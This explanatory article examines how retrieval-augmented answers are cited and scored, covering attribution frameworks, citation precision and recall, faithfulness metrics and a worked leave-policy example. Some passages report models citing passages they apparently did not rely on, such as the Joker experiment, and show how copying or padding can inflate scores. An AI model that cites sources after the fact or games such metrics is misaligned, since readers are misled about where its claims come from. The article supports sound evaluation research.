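# Citation accuracy in retrieval-augmented answers: what faithfulness scores show about grounding and about usefulness

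## How a retrieval-augmented answer is made and why it carries citations

A retrieval-augmented answer is one that a language model writes after a search step gives it documents to draw on. Web search assistants and company help desks often work this way. The answer usually carries citations, which link its sentences to sources. OpenAI's web search tool adds them by default, and OpenAI tells developers to keep them visible and clickable. Developers grade such answers with citation-accuracy and faithfulness scores, which compare the answer's statements with the documents. How useful a high score is depends partly on how the answer and its citations were produced.

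Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a retriever, which finds documents, to a generator, the language model that writes. A language model on its own stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, where knowledge is hard to update or inspect. A document store is easier to update and inspect, and it can also hold material that no training run has covered, such as this week's prices or a firm's internal rules.

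### From question to written answer

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides the process into seven stages. In the first, indexing, the system converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text and cuts it into passages before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, kept that length because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page, and because more short passages fit into the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The textbook suggests somewhat longer passages that overlap by 10 to 15%, so that a cut in an awkward place loses less context.

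The index holds each passage in two forms. One records its words, which helps match names, numbers and exact phrases. The other is an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, so a question about "holiday" can match a passage about "annual leave".

The system first turns the question into one or more search queries, sometimes by rephrasing it or splitting it into parts. It then retrieves a wide set of candidate passages from the index (200 in the textbook's sample program), and a slower but more accurate model ranks them by relevance. During context assembly, the system removes duplicates and, if designed to, favors recent documents. The textbook recommends sending six to twelve passages to the language model, which receives them with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. Finally, the system shows the sources next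 to the answer and keeps a log.

In the original design of Lewis and colleagues the passages entered the answer through a formula. For a question x, a possible answer y and a retrieved passage z,

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the top few passages. The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how relevant the passage is, and the second is the probability that the generator would write this answer with that passage in front of it. A passage with a high relevance weight thus has more say in the answer. Many later systems drop the weighting and simply paste the passages into the model's input, which, as Es, James and colleagues (2023) note in *Ragas*, can also work well.

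Under either design, the generator can still draw on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the right answer. A program that could only copy from the documents would have scored zero on those questions. This ability helps users but makes it harder to tell where an answer came from, because finding a passage in the model's input does not establish that the model used it.

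Newer "agentic" systems let the model run the search itself. It can decide whether to search, read the results, and try again with a better query. The output still has passages, an answer, and citation markers that connect them.

### Where the markers come from

Standard retrieval-augmented generation does not produce citations by itself, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. Developers have to add them. In the most common arrangement, the system searches first, and the model then writes citation markers as it writes the answer. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide advises developers to specify in their instructions what a marker looks like, where it goes, when to cite, and what to do when support is missing. The model predicts each marker just as it predicts the words around it, so it can wrongly place a "2" at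 the end of a sentence.

Another method reverses the order, so the model answers from memory and a separate search then looks for a passage that fits each sentence. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods using ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. The answers were about equally correct (38.3 against 40.4 on their measure), but the citations differed in quality. An automatic check found that the cited passages fully supported about 27% of statements when citations were added afterwards, compared with about 74% when the model received passages in advance.

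A stricter method is to make the model quote its sources. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system built at the AI company DeepMind. Once the model begins a quotation, the software can restrict it to exact strings from the retrieved documents. A reader can then be certain that the quoted words appear in the source, but someone still has to check whether they support the answer.

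### What a citation promises the reader

The early systems included references mainly to save people work. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model at OpenAI to browse the web and collect extracts. Human labelers judged whether its answers were accurate, and without references they would have had to research every question from scratch. Menick and colleagues gave a similar reason for providing references to ordinary users, who without them must either believe a fluent answer or fact-check it themselves.

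Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia. By their definition, every statement about the outside world should have citations that fully support it, and every citation should support the statement it is attached to. This applies even to statements like "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. They asked 34 people to examine answers from four commercial search engines, collected in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures should not be taken to describe current systems, but they show that an answer can look thoroughly sourced when about half its sentences lack full support from their citations.

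### Claims, passages, checkers and human labels

To test the promise, evaluators compare small pieces of the answer with small pieces of the sources. A **claim** is one checkable statement in an answer. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as a unit, but acknowledged that a sentence such as "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims that a reader could check separately. Es and colleagues instead have a language model split the sentences into shorter assertions. The cited words sometimes give only part of a claim. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), the citation is attached to the single word "tallest", but the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

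A **passage** is a piece of a retrieved document that the model receives or that the answer cites. It may be a 100-word extract or, in some commercial products, an entire web page.

A **checker** is a program that decides whether a passage supports a claim. Some checkers are entailment models, which researchers train on pairs of texts to recognise when the first, if true, makes the second true. Gao and colleagues used one called TRUE, which takes a passage and a statement and returns 1 if the passage supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't. Other checkers are general-purpose language models instructed to do the same job. Ragas, the evaluation toolkit of Es and colleagues, gives the model the passages and a list of statements and prompts it to answer yes or no on whether the passages support each one.

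A **human label** is a person's judgment on the same question, and researchers use it as the standard for testing a checker. Raters need instructions and some supervision. Menick and colleagues asked their raters whether an answer was a plausible reply and, separately, whether the quoted evidence supported it. They took training data only from raters whose preferences between answers agreed closely enough with the researchers' own.

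### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

A citation is verifiable if the reader can follow the marker and find the claim confirmed in the source. Many readers will also take the citation to mean that the information came from that source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the marker "a promise about provenance". The literature uses "faithfulness" for both verifiability and provenance, which makes it hard to follow.

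Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved passages, so they are describing agreement between two texts. Research on explaining what models do uses the word differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They add that human judges cannot assess faithfulness in this sense, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Similarly, a reader can judge whether a sentence agrees with the passage it cites, but cannot see whether the model used that passage.

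Wallat and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and then looked for a document that matched. The answer and citation would be the same either way. Khan and Bhuyan found a model doing something close to the second. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages. A model may also do the reverse, drawing on a passage and citing it for a statement that the passage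 does not contain.

Anthropic has described the passages cited by *Citations*, a feature of its Claude models, in two different ways. In the documentation, they are passages that "support each claim", while in the launch announcement (Anthropic, 2025), they are passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". A checker can test whether a passage supports a claim, but testing whether Claude used it takes an experiment on the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it an unverified assumption that cited documents causally influenced the statements they accompany, and Menick and colleagues had earlier stated plainly that their method was not designed to guarantee such influence.

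The two senses also get mixed within a single evaluation. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report on answering scientific questions, gives GPT-5.5 a "Citation Faithfulness" score of 0.417, computed with Ragas metrics, and interprets this as "low reliance on cited contexts". The team also audited some answers by hand, and the conclusion may well be right, but the score alone is not enough to show it. A model that relied on a passage but misread it would also score low, and one that answered from memory and then found a matching passage would score high.

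From here on, a passage *supports* a claim if a reader could say "according to this passage" and then the claim. *Reliance* means that the cited passage influenced what the model wrote, whatever a particular paper calls it. A *faithfulness score* is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, whether or not the answer cites the right passage.

### An example: carrying over leave

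An invented case shows how these notions apply. In December 2026 an employee asks a company's assistant how many unused leave days carry into next year and what must be done. The search step returns three passages:

- **P1**, from the 2024 handbook: up to five unused days carry over automatically, and no approval is needed.
- **P2**, from the 2026 handbook, which is now in force: up to ten unused days carry over if the manager approves by 15 December.
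- **P3**, from a history of the policy: the company introduced it in 1998 and revised it in 2011.

All three are about carrying over leave, so a search by words or by meaning could easily return them together. The system will leave out the old handbook only if it has a rule favoring current documents. Here are four answers a model might write from these passages, each with two claims.

| Answer | First claim | Cites | Second claim | Cites |
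|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to ten unused days can carry into next year. | P2 | Your manager must approve this by 15 December. | P2 |
| B | Up to five unused days can carry into next year. | P1 | This happens automatically, without approval. | P1 |
| C | The company introduced the carry-over policy in 1998. | P3 | It revised the policy in 2011. | P3 |
| D | Up to ten unused days can carry into next year. | P1 | Your manager must approve this by 15 December. | nothing |

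Which of these answers would get a good score, and which would help the employee?

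## What it means for a source to support a statement

Before scoring the four answers about leave, someone has to decide which passages support which claims. This is easy for P3, which contains nothing about how many days carry over. It is harder when a passage supports only half a sentence, or supports it only for a reader who knows some extra fact. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework for such judgments, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Liu and colleagues used it in their audit of search engines.

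### The "according to" test

AIS formally defines the "according to" test. A statement s, made at time t, is attributable to a set P of source parts, such as paragraphs or tables, if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The time matters because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true now but was false in 2010. The generic hearer is an imagined ordinary reader with no special knowledge of the speaker. Rashkin and colleagues accept that differences in culture and expertise will affect real annotators' verdicts.

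A statement's meaning also depends on what came before it. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the answer "He was 25 years old" means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Linguists call this spelled-out version an explicature, and AIS applies the test to it rather than to the original words. A sentence that nobody can interpret fails without being checked against the source. The framework doesn't cover questions or commands, because "according to the source, have you heard that album?" makes no sense.

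### The human studies

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators work in two stages. Annotators first saw the model's output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and said whether they could understand all of the output. They then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported everything in the output. The source was hidden at first because readers may use it to make sense of a vague sentence. In the second stage, annotators were told to consider whether the source's author would agree with the interpretation, a standard taken from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American radio network. They had to answer "no" if any detail was unsupported, so an answer of "late 1904" fails if the passage says that the New York subway opened in 1904.

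Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, rated the texts after training on pilot examples. Five of them judged each output, and the majority decided. The studies covered four tasks, with 200 outputs from each model and 200 human-written texts for the same task. The table gives the share of understandable texts that passed the second stage and how well annotators agreed at that stage. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

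| Task (dataset) | Models' outputs that passed | Human-written texts that passed | Pairs of annotators agreeing | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in conversation (QReCC) | 22–88% | 88% | 89% | 0.76 |
| Chatting about a topic (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 20–92% | 16% | 88% | 0.79 |
| Summarizing news (CNN/DailyMail) | 87–99% | 54% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Describing a table (ToTTo) | 85–89% | 91% | 92% | 0.74 |

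The annotators agreed well for a difficult reading task. Some human-written texts scored low because their writers added material that was not in the source. The Wizard of Wikipedia writers added their own opinions and experiences, and the news summaries sometimes included facts from outside the article, such as a football club's place at the bottom of its league.

Trained annotators may agree with each other and still be too lenient. Two of the study's authors rated 50 examples from each of two tasks and reached a consensus through discussion. Individual annotators' judgments of support matched that consensus 86% of the time for summaries and 78% for conversational answers. When they differed, the authors were usually stricter. Many of the disagreements about conversational answers concerned names. For instance, one answer credited John Mayer with creating a charity fund, but the matching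 sentence in the document used only the name "mayer".

### Hard cases

A sentence may need more than one source to support it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence crediting cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, where one cited page covers the first benefit and another covers the second. Under AIS, the sentence counts as supported because P can contain several parts, but an annotator who sees only one page will disagree. Liu and colleagues therefore asked about each citation separately and then about all of them together, as did *MedCite* (2025), a study of medical answers. In the evaluation described in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, judged only the first document cited for each sentence, so the cycling sentence could be rated partially supported at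 best.

Dropping a qualifier can make a statement unsupported. Under the AIS instructions, an output fails if it omits important context or changes even slight details. P2 allows ten days to carry over if the manager approves by 15 December. "Up to ten unused days can carry into next year" passes, since "can" leaves room for a condition, but "Ten unused days will carry into next year" fails because it drops the condition. Other guidelines label the same fault differently. In the *InsightRAG* (2026) rubric, a claim that overstates its source is "partially supported". In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tell their automatic judges to accept wording weaker than the source but to consider stronger wording "fabricated".

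People also miss such omissions. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found a sentence whose original human label was "faithful", although it presented certain concentrations as applying generally. The source gave those concentrations for two named laboratory systems and noted that other systems used different ones.

AIS annotators must apply the test strictly, without assumptions beyond the text, but Rashkin and colleagues concede that raters inevitably draw on what they know. Ding and colleagues argue that the appeal to a generic hearer hides this problem. In one of their examples, a news article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket sees full support, while another reader sees none.

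One solution is a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for a sentence that follows from the document plus outside knowledge but not from the document alone. Annotators had to link a reliable web page for the missing fact. About 9% of 2,044 sentences from summaries written by language models received this label. Under the guidelines in *ragR* (2026), annotators instead go by the most literal evidence in front of them when in doubt. This rule is easier to apply, but it will reject some sentences that most readers would accept.

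Under AIS, a source can support a number that the reader must calculate. A passage that dates Harrison's birth to February 1943 and the album's release to November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Rounding also causes disputes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) treats it as debatable whether a document that says 1001 supports a claim of 1000.

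Suppose an assistant quotes only "up to ten unused days carry over" from P2. Every word is in the handbook, but out of context the quotation misleads the employee. It fails AIS if P is the whole passage, but passes if the annotator compares the answer only with the quoted words. The verdict therefore depends on how much of the source the annotator sees.

An exact quotation may support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged 70 clinical claims paired with verbatim quotations. The sample deliberately included many doubtful pairs. One annotator rated 28 claims as only partially supported, and the other rated 27 that way. They disagreed on six pairs, but in only one of these did one annotator find full support and the other find none.

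Standards differ on whether a source that reports someone's view also supports that view as fact. If a newspaper writes that a minister considers a bridge safe, the NPR standard suggests that it has not said the bridge is safe, since the reporter could reasonably object to that reading. Ding and colleagues are more permissive. They allow a summary to state the content of a quotation as fact if the document clearly names the speaker, but require it to keep the uncertainty if the speaker is anonymous. Under their rule, the minister's name would be enough. Raters can also overlook the difference between a proposal and a decision. Zhang and colleagues found a sentence labelled faithful which said that a city would provide a parcel of land for housing, when the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms.

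### Full, partial and no support

AIS is a yes-or-no judgment, and a partly supported statement counts as a no. Many evaluators use three levels instead because they want to know how far a citation falls short. For Liu and colleagues, a citation gives full support if it backs all the information in the statement, partial support if it backs some of it while the rest is missing or contradicted, and no support if it backs none.

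*CiteEval* (2025) discusses a typical case of partial support, in which an answer cites one source for the statement that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The source covers the hub, but the model supplied the part about the switch from memory. A reader who sees the citation may well trust both parts.

Annotators have the most trouble with the middle level, partial support. In *SimInter* (2026), three people each labelled 105 claims. In 32% of the comparisons between two annotators, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". When the researchers merged those two labels, all three people agreed on 85.7% of claims. Annotators in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) also often confused partial support with irrelevance. Written definitions don't eliminate the disagreement. The two annotators in *Single-Round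 Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) had the same definitions and instructions to be strict, yet one called 10 of 100 claims partial and the other called 3 partial.

Evaluators often reduce three levels of support to two when they report results. AIS counts partial support as a failure, while *InsightRAG* counts it as supported. The same judgments can therefore produce quite different support rates, so a reader comparing two systems needs to know which convention each evaluation used.

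### Sentence or smaller claim

The sentence about the hub and the switch is partially supported as a whole, but splitting it in two gives one fully supported claim and one unsupported claim. Rashkin and colleagues evaluated the largest unit, the entire output, so one bad detail was enough to fail it. They wanted to catch summaries that are accurate in each part but misleading as a whole, such as those that tell events in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues evaluated sentences, mainly for simplicity, because linguists have no settled definition of a claim.

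Judging support over large units of text can be too harsh. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) argues that scoring whole sentences penalizes a sentence for one unsupported part, even when its other parts have good sources, and so rewards unnatural text made of short, single-claim sentences.

Judgments of whole sentences can also be too lenient, because a reader may overlook a small error among correct statements. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a biomedical example in which a sentence lists three effects of a gene variant on nerve cells. The evidence supports two and contradicts the third, that the variant causes certain cells to degenerate. An automatic check of the whole sentence returned "support", but the check caught the false part when the sentence was split into separate claims.

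Zhang and colleagues tested whether people also make this mistake. They took four collections of summaries, each summary with a single human verdict, and had five language models judge the summaries sentence by sentence. They then combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies the official rule, under which one unsupported sentence fails the whole summary, while the mean gives credit for supported sentences. In two collections, the human verdicts followed the mean more closely than the minimum with all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five.

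The researchers also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. This suggests that many people approve a text when most of it is right, whatever the instructions require. The same happens within sentences. In two further collections, all five models found an unsupported part in 13.9% and 9.8% of the sentences people had labelled faithful. Manual checks confirmed only 4 of 10 of these in the first collection and 5 of 10 in the second, so the true rates are probably lower. In one confirmed case, the sentence said that a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

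Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A program may extract "John Smith supports government regulations", which sounds complete but omits the topic, electric vehicles. The paper proposes that missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict. *Molecular Facts* (2024) recommends claims that are small but keep enough detail to identify who or what they are about. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that finer splitting does not reliably improve checking, and that its effect varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker.

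### What the definition leaves out

Rashkin and colleagues call checking against a known source "a necessary but not sufficient step in ensuring the quality of generated text". Their instructions tell annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which they leave to a separate evaluation. Answer B in the leave example therefore passes, because up to five days do carry over automatically under the 2024 handbook. But an employee who relied on that answer would be following a rule that no longer applies.

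Annotators must also ignore whether the statement answers the question. In one of the studies, a user asked which era the British Invasion in music happened in, and the model replied with a list of bands. The document named those bands, so the reply passed, just as answer C passes by giving the history of the leave policy.

The test also does not require the model to have used the source. Rashkin and colleagues describe attribution as "the accurate use of source documents", but their annotators compared only the finished text with the document. As a sanity check, the conversational study included two models that never received the document. Annotators still judged 25% and 22% of these models' understandable answers to be fully supported by it. Those answers may have come from training or from earlier turns in the conversation.

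## How citation precision, citation recall and faithfulness scores are calculated

Once someone has judged whether each passage supports each claim, the scores are simple fractions. Two teams can start from the same judgments and report very different percentages if they count different things.

### Scores from human judgments

Liu and colleagues defined two citation scores that later evaluations adapted. Their annotators first remove sentences that need no citation, such as a question to the user or a remark by the system about itself. Citation recall is then

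recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (statements that need a citation).

For this score, annotators judge all of a sentence's citations together.

Citation precision looks at the citations one by one. Let N be the number of citations in the answer, T_fs the number that fully support their statement, and T_ps the number of partially supporting citations that earn credit. Then

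precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N.

A citation that partially supports a statement counts toward precision only if the statement's citations fully support it together and no single citation does. The sentence about cycling cites one page on cardiovascular health and another on cholesterol. Both pages count, so precision is 2/2. If the sentence also cited a third page that covered both benefits, only that page would count and precision would drop to 1/3.

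A system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. A system that placed one safe citation in a long answer would have perfect precision and low recall. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

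One worked example has three statements. The first cites two pages that support it only when taken together, the second cites a page that does not support it, and the third cites nothing. Recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/3, which gives an F1 of 4/9, or about 0.44.

### The automatic version in ALCE

People are slow and expensive judges, so Gao and colleagues built a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), in which the checker TRUE takes their place. Write φ(passages, s) for TRUE's verdict, 1 or 0, on whether the passages support statement s. For a statement s with a set of citations C,

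recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1, and otherwise 0.

An answer's citation recall is the average of its sentences' recall scores. ALCE counts every sentence because Gao and colleagues found that almost all the sentences models write need a citation.

Precision is harder to automate because TRUE answers only yes or no and cannot report partial support. ALCE works around this by removing one citation at a time. It treats a citation c as irrelevant if both of these hold:

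φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement alone and the other cited passages support it without that passage. A citation scores 1 if the cited passages together support the statement and the citation is not irrelevant. If the passages together do not support the statement, every citation scores 0. Two passages that each fully support a statement both score 1, even though one would be enough. Gao and colleagues wanted both to count because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

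The removal test works for the cycling sentence when it cites two pages, because removing either one leaves the sentence without full support. If the sentence also cites a second page on cholesterol, all three citations count under Liu and colleagues' rule. ALCE, however, marks each cholesterol page as irrelevant, because the other two pages still support the sentence without it. Precision falls to 1/3, although the sentence needs one of the two cholesterol pages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test wrongly penalizes some partially supporting citations. They tried asking ChatGPT to identify partial support instead, but the results were poor.

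*ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related case, in which one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of the sentence's claims. ALCE counts the second passage as redundant, even though it is a reasonable citation for that claim.

Changing the precision formula can also change how models rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers with ALCE's precision formula and with its own revised version. GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision was 39.5 with ALCE's formula and 72.3 with the revised one, which moved it from last to fourth among seven models given examples in their prompt. Its recall hardly changed, at 23.7 and 26.1.

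Errors in the scoring code can also change precision. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that an earlier version of the study's code credited any citation that supported its statement alone, without first testing whether all the statement's citations supported it together. This test matters because a checker's result may change when it receives more text, even though adding passages cannot logically remove support. Restoring the test lowered precision for the same answers from 0.56 to 0.51 on one collection of questions.

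### The faithfulness score

Ragas, the toolkit of Es and colleagues, ignores citation markers. If S is the set of short statements that a language model extracts from the answer, and V is the set of those that it judges the retrieved passages to support, the score is

F = |V| / |S|.

Ragas' current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, still gives this formula and illustrates it with a passage that describes Einstein as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" is split into two claims, one about the place and one about the date. The passage supports the first but contradicts the second, so the score is 1/2. ALCE would give the answer 0 because it evaluates the sentence as a whole.

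A few months before Ragas appeared, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had made the case for splitting answers this way. They asked language models for short biographies and broke each one into "atomic facts", short sentences that convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If A is the list of facts in an answer, the answer's score is

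f = (number of facts in A that the knowledge source supports) / |A|,

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the requests it answers.

FActScore differs from Ragas mainly in its knowledge source. Min and colleagues checked every biography against Wikipedia, which they chose in advance because it covers people well and rarely contradicts itself. Ragas checks an answer against whatever the search step returns. If that is a page with a wrong date and the model repeats it, the faithfulness score stays high, whereas FActScore would mark the date as unsupported if Wikipedia had the right one.

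Min and colleagues say their formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The Ragas formula also weights every statement equally. Retrieved passages often contradict each other, as P1 and P2 do in the leave example. An answer that said both that five days carry over automatically and that ten carry over with approval would score 2/2.

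Other toolkits use the word "faithfulness" for a different calculation. DeepEval, for example, counts the claims that do not contradict the retrieved passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used it to compare several search methods, all of which scored between 0.893 and 0.902. When a model answered without any passages, its answers scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict. They would have scored close to zero under the Ragas formula because there were no passages to support their claims.

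### Scoring the four leave answers

In answers A, B and C, each citation points to a passage that fully supports its claim. Answer D cites P1 for the ten-day limit, but P1 gives a limit of five days. D also has no citation for the manager's approval.

| Answer | Citation precision | Citation recall | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: current rule, correct citations | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| B: old rule, correct citations | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
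| C: history of the policy, correct citations | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| D: current rule, wrong and missing citations | 0/1 | 0/2 | 2/2 |

A, B and C tie for first on every score, so a developer who had only these scores would have no reason to prefer A. But only A helps the employee, since B gives the outdated rule and C does not answer the question.

D has the same wording as A, so an employee who believed it without checking would do the right thing. D ranks last on the citation scores because nobody could confirm it from its citations. An employee who opened P1 to check would find the five-day limit and might reject a correct answer. D's faithfulness score is perfect because the search step had returned P2, which supports both claims.

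If an answer has a high faithfulness score but low citation scores, developers can tell that the retrieved passages support its content and the problem lies in the citation markers. A low faithfulness score with high citation scores should not occur when both kinds of score use the same claims and a consistent checker, because every cited passage is also a retrieved one. Developers need both kinds of score to locate the problem, but Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) write in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* that practitioners often report attribution scores interchangeably, as if a rise meant the same thing whichever score and benchmark they used.

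A system can also earn nearly perfect citation scores by copying. Gao and colleagues tested this by presenting the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, with a citation to that result. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the text contained only 18.9% of the short answers the questions called for, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. When they presented the entire passage, the citation scores rose to 99.4%, but the text read much less like a human answer. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores.

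### Choices that change the score

Splitting an answer into claims and scoring each one can distinguish answers that an all-or-nothing rule would score the same. Min and colleagues show two biographies that score 66.7% and 10.0% by atomic fact, but would both score zero if any unsupported fact failed the whole biography.

Splitting also lets a model dilute its errors. An answer with one supported claim and one invented claim scores 1/2. Adding eight accurate statements about the history of the policy raises the score to 9/10, but the invented claim remains and the employee has more to read.

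Scores also depend on how much evidence the checker receives at once. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* computed the Ragas score by comparing each statement with the retrieved documents one at a time, because the documents did not fit into the checker together. A claim that needs two documents fails under this method, although it would pass under the original one.

**Credit for partial support.** *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) assigns 1 to full support, 0.5 to partial support and 0 to no support. TREC is an annual series of shared tests run by NIST. In the paper's example, the first of three sentences cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Under ALCE's rules, the same answer would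 have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3.

The credit given for partial support can change the score considerably. In one part of their study, human judges labelled 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages without seeing a model's verdict. They found full support in 2,752, partial support in 1,652 and no support in 2,338. The support rate for these pairs is 41% if partial support counts for nothing, 53% if it counts as half and 65% if it counts in full.

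Each sentence could have up to 20 citations, and the budget did not cover checking them all, so the judges read only the first passage each sentence cited. Thakur and colleagues point out that weighted precision and recall are therefore identical whenever every sentence has a citation. They describe precision as a penalty for citing too much, but a system could add 19 irrelevant citations after a good first one without lowering its score.

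Liu and colleagues want a citation even for obvious statements. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses a language model to label whether each sampled sentence needs a citation, and discards those labeled as not needing one. This is closer to how citations are used in ordinary writing, but the score also depends on how the model labels the sentences.

Some evaluations check cited and uncited statements separately. *ReportBench* (2025) examined reports by "deep research" agents, systems that run many searches and write a long text with sources. OpenAI's agent wrote an average of 88.2 cited statements per report, and 78.9% of them agreed with their sources. It also wrote an average of 38.9 uncited statements per report. *ReportBench* used models with web access to check these, and 95.8% were rated correct. If every uncited statement counted as a failure, as it does in citation recall, about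 55% of all statements would count as supported. Most of the uncited statements may well be true, but a reader would have to look elsewhere to confirm them.

**Averaging.** The four leave answers contain seven citations, of which six are correct. Pooling the citations, which shows how often a citation is correct, gives a precision of 6/7, or 86%. Averaging the precision of each answer, which shows how a typical answer does, gives 75%, because D's single bad citation counts as much as the two good ones in any other answer. The difference grows when answers vary in length. If one report has 90 correct citations out of 100 and another has none correct out of two, the pooled figure is 88% and the average per report is 45%.

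A refusal such as "I could not find the current policy" may contain no checkable claims and no citations, so the formulas divide zero by zero. Min and colleagues exclude refusals from the average, which gives scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search engine Perplexity. But InstructGPT almost never declined to write a biography, whereas ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time and Perplexity 9.3%. If refusals counted as zero, the scores would be 42.3%, 50.0% and 64.9%, and ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink by about half.

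Leaving refusals out raises the score of a model that answers only easy questions, while counting them as zero lowers the score of a model that honestly reports it found nothing. In an audit of four search engines, however, Liu and colleagues found no sign that declining more often went with better results. One engine declined 22.7% of queries and the other three less than 0.5%.

### Checking the original source or a compressed version

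Retrieved passages can be long, so some systems shorten them before the model reads them. The model then cites the shortened text, and an evaluator must choose whether to check the citation against that text or the original.

Mody measured the difference on 944 ambiguous factual questions and 976 questions about research papers. The same model wrote all the answers, and an entailment model scored the citations with ALCE's formulas. In one setup, a program called RECOMP replaced the passages for the factual questions with a summary about 8% as long. Citation precision was 0.86 when the checker compared the answers with the summaries and 0.12 when it compared them with the original passages. For the questions about research papers, the figures were 0.55 and 0.06.

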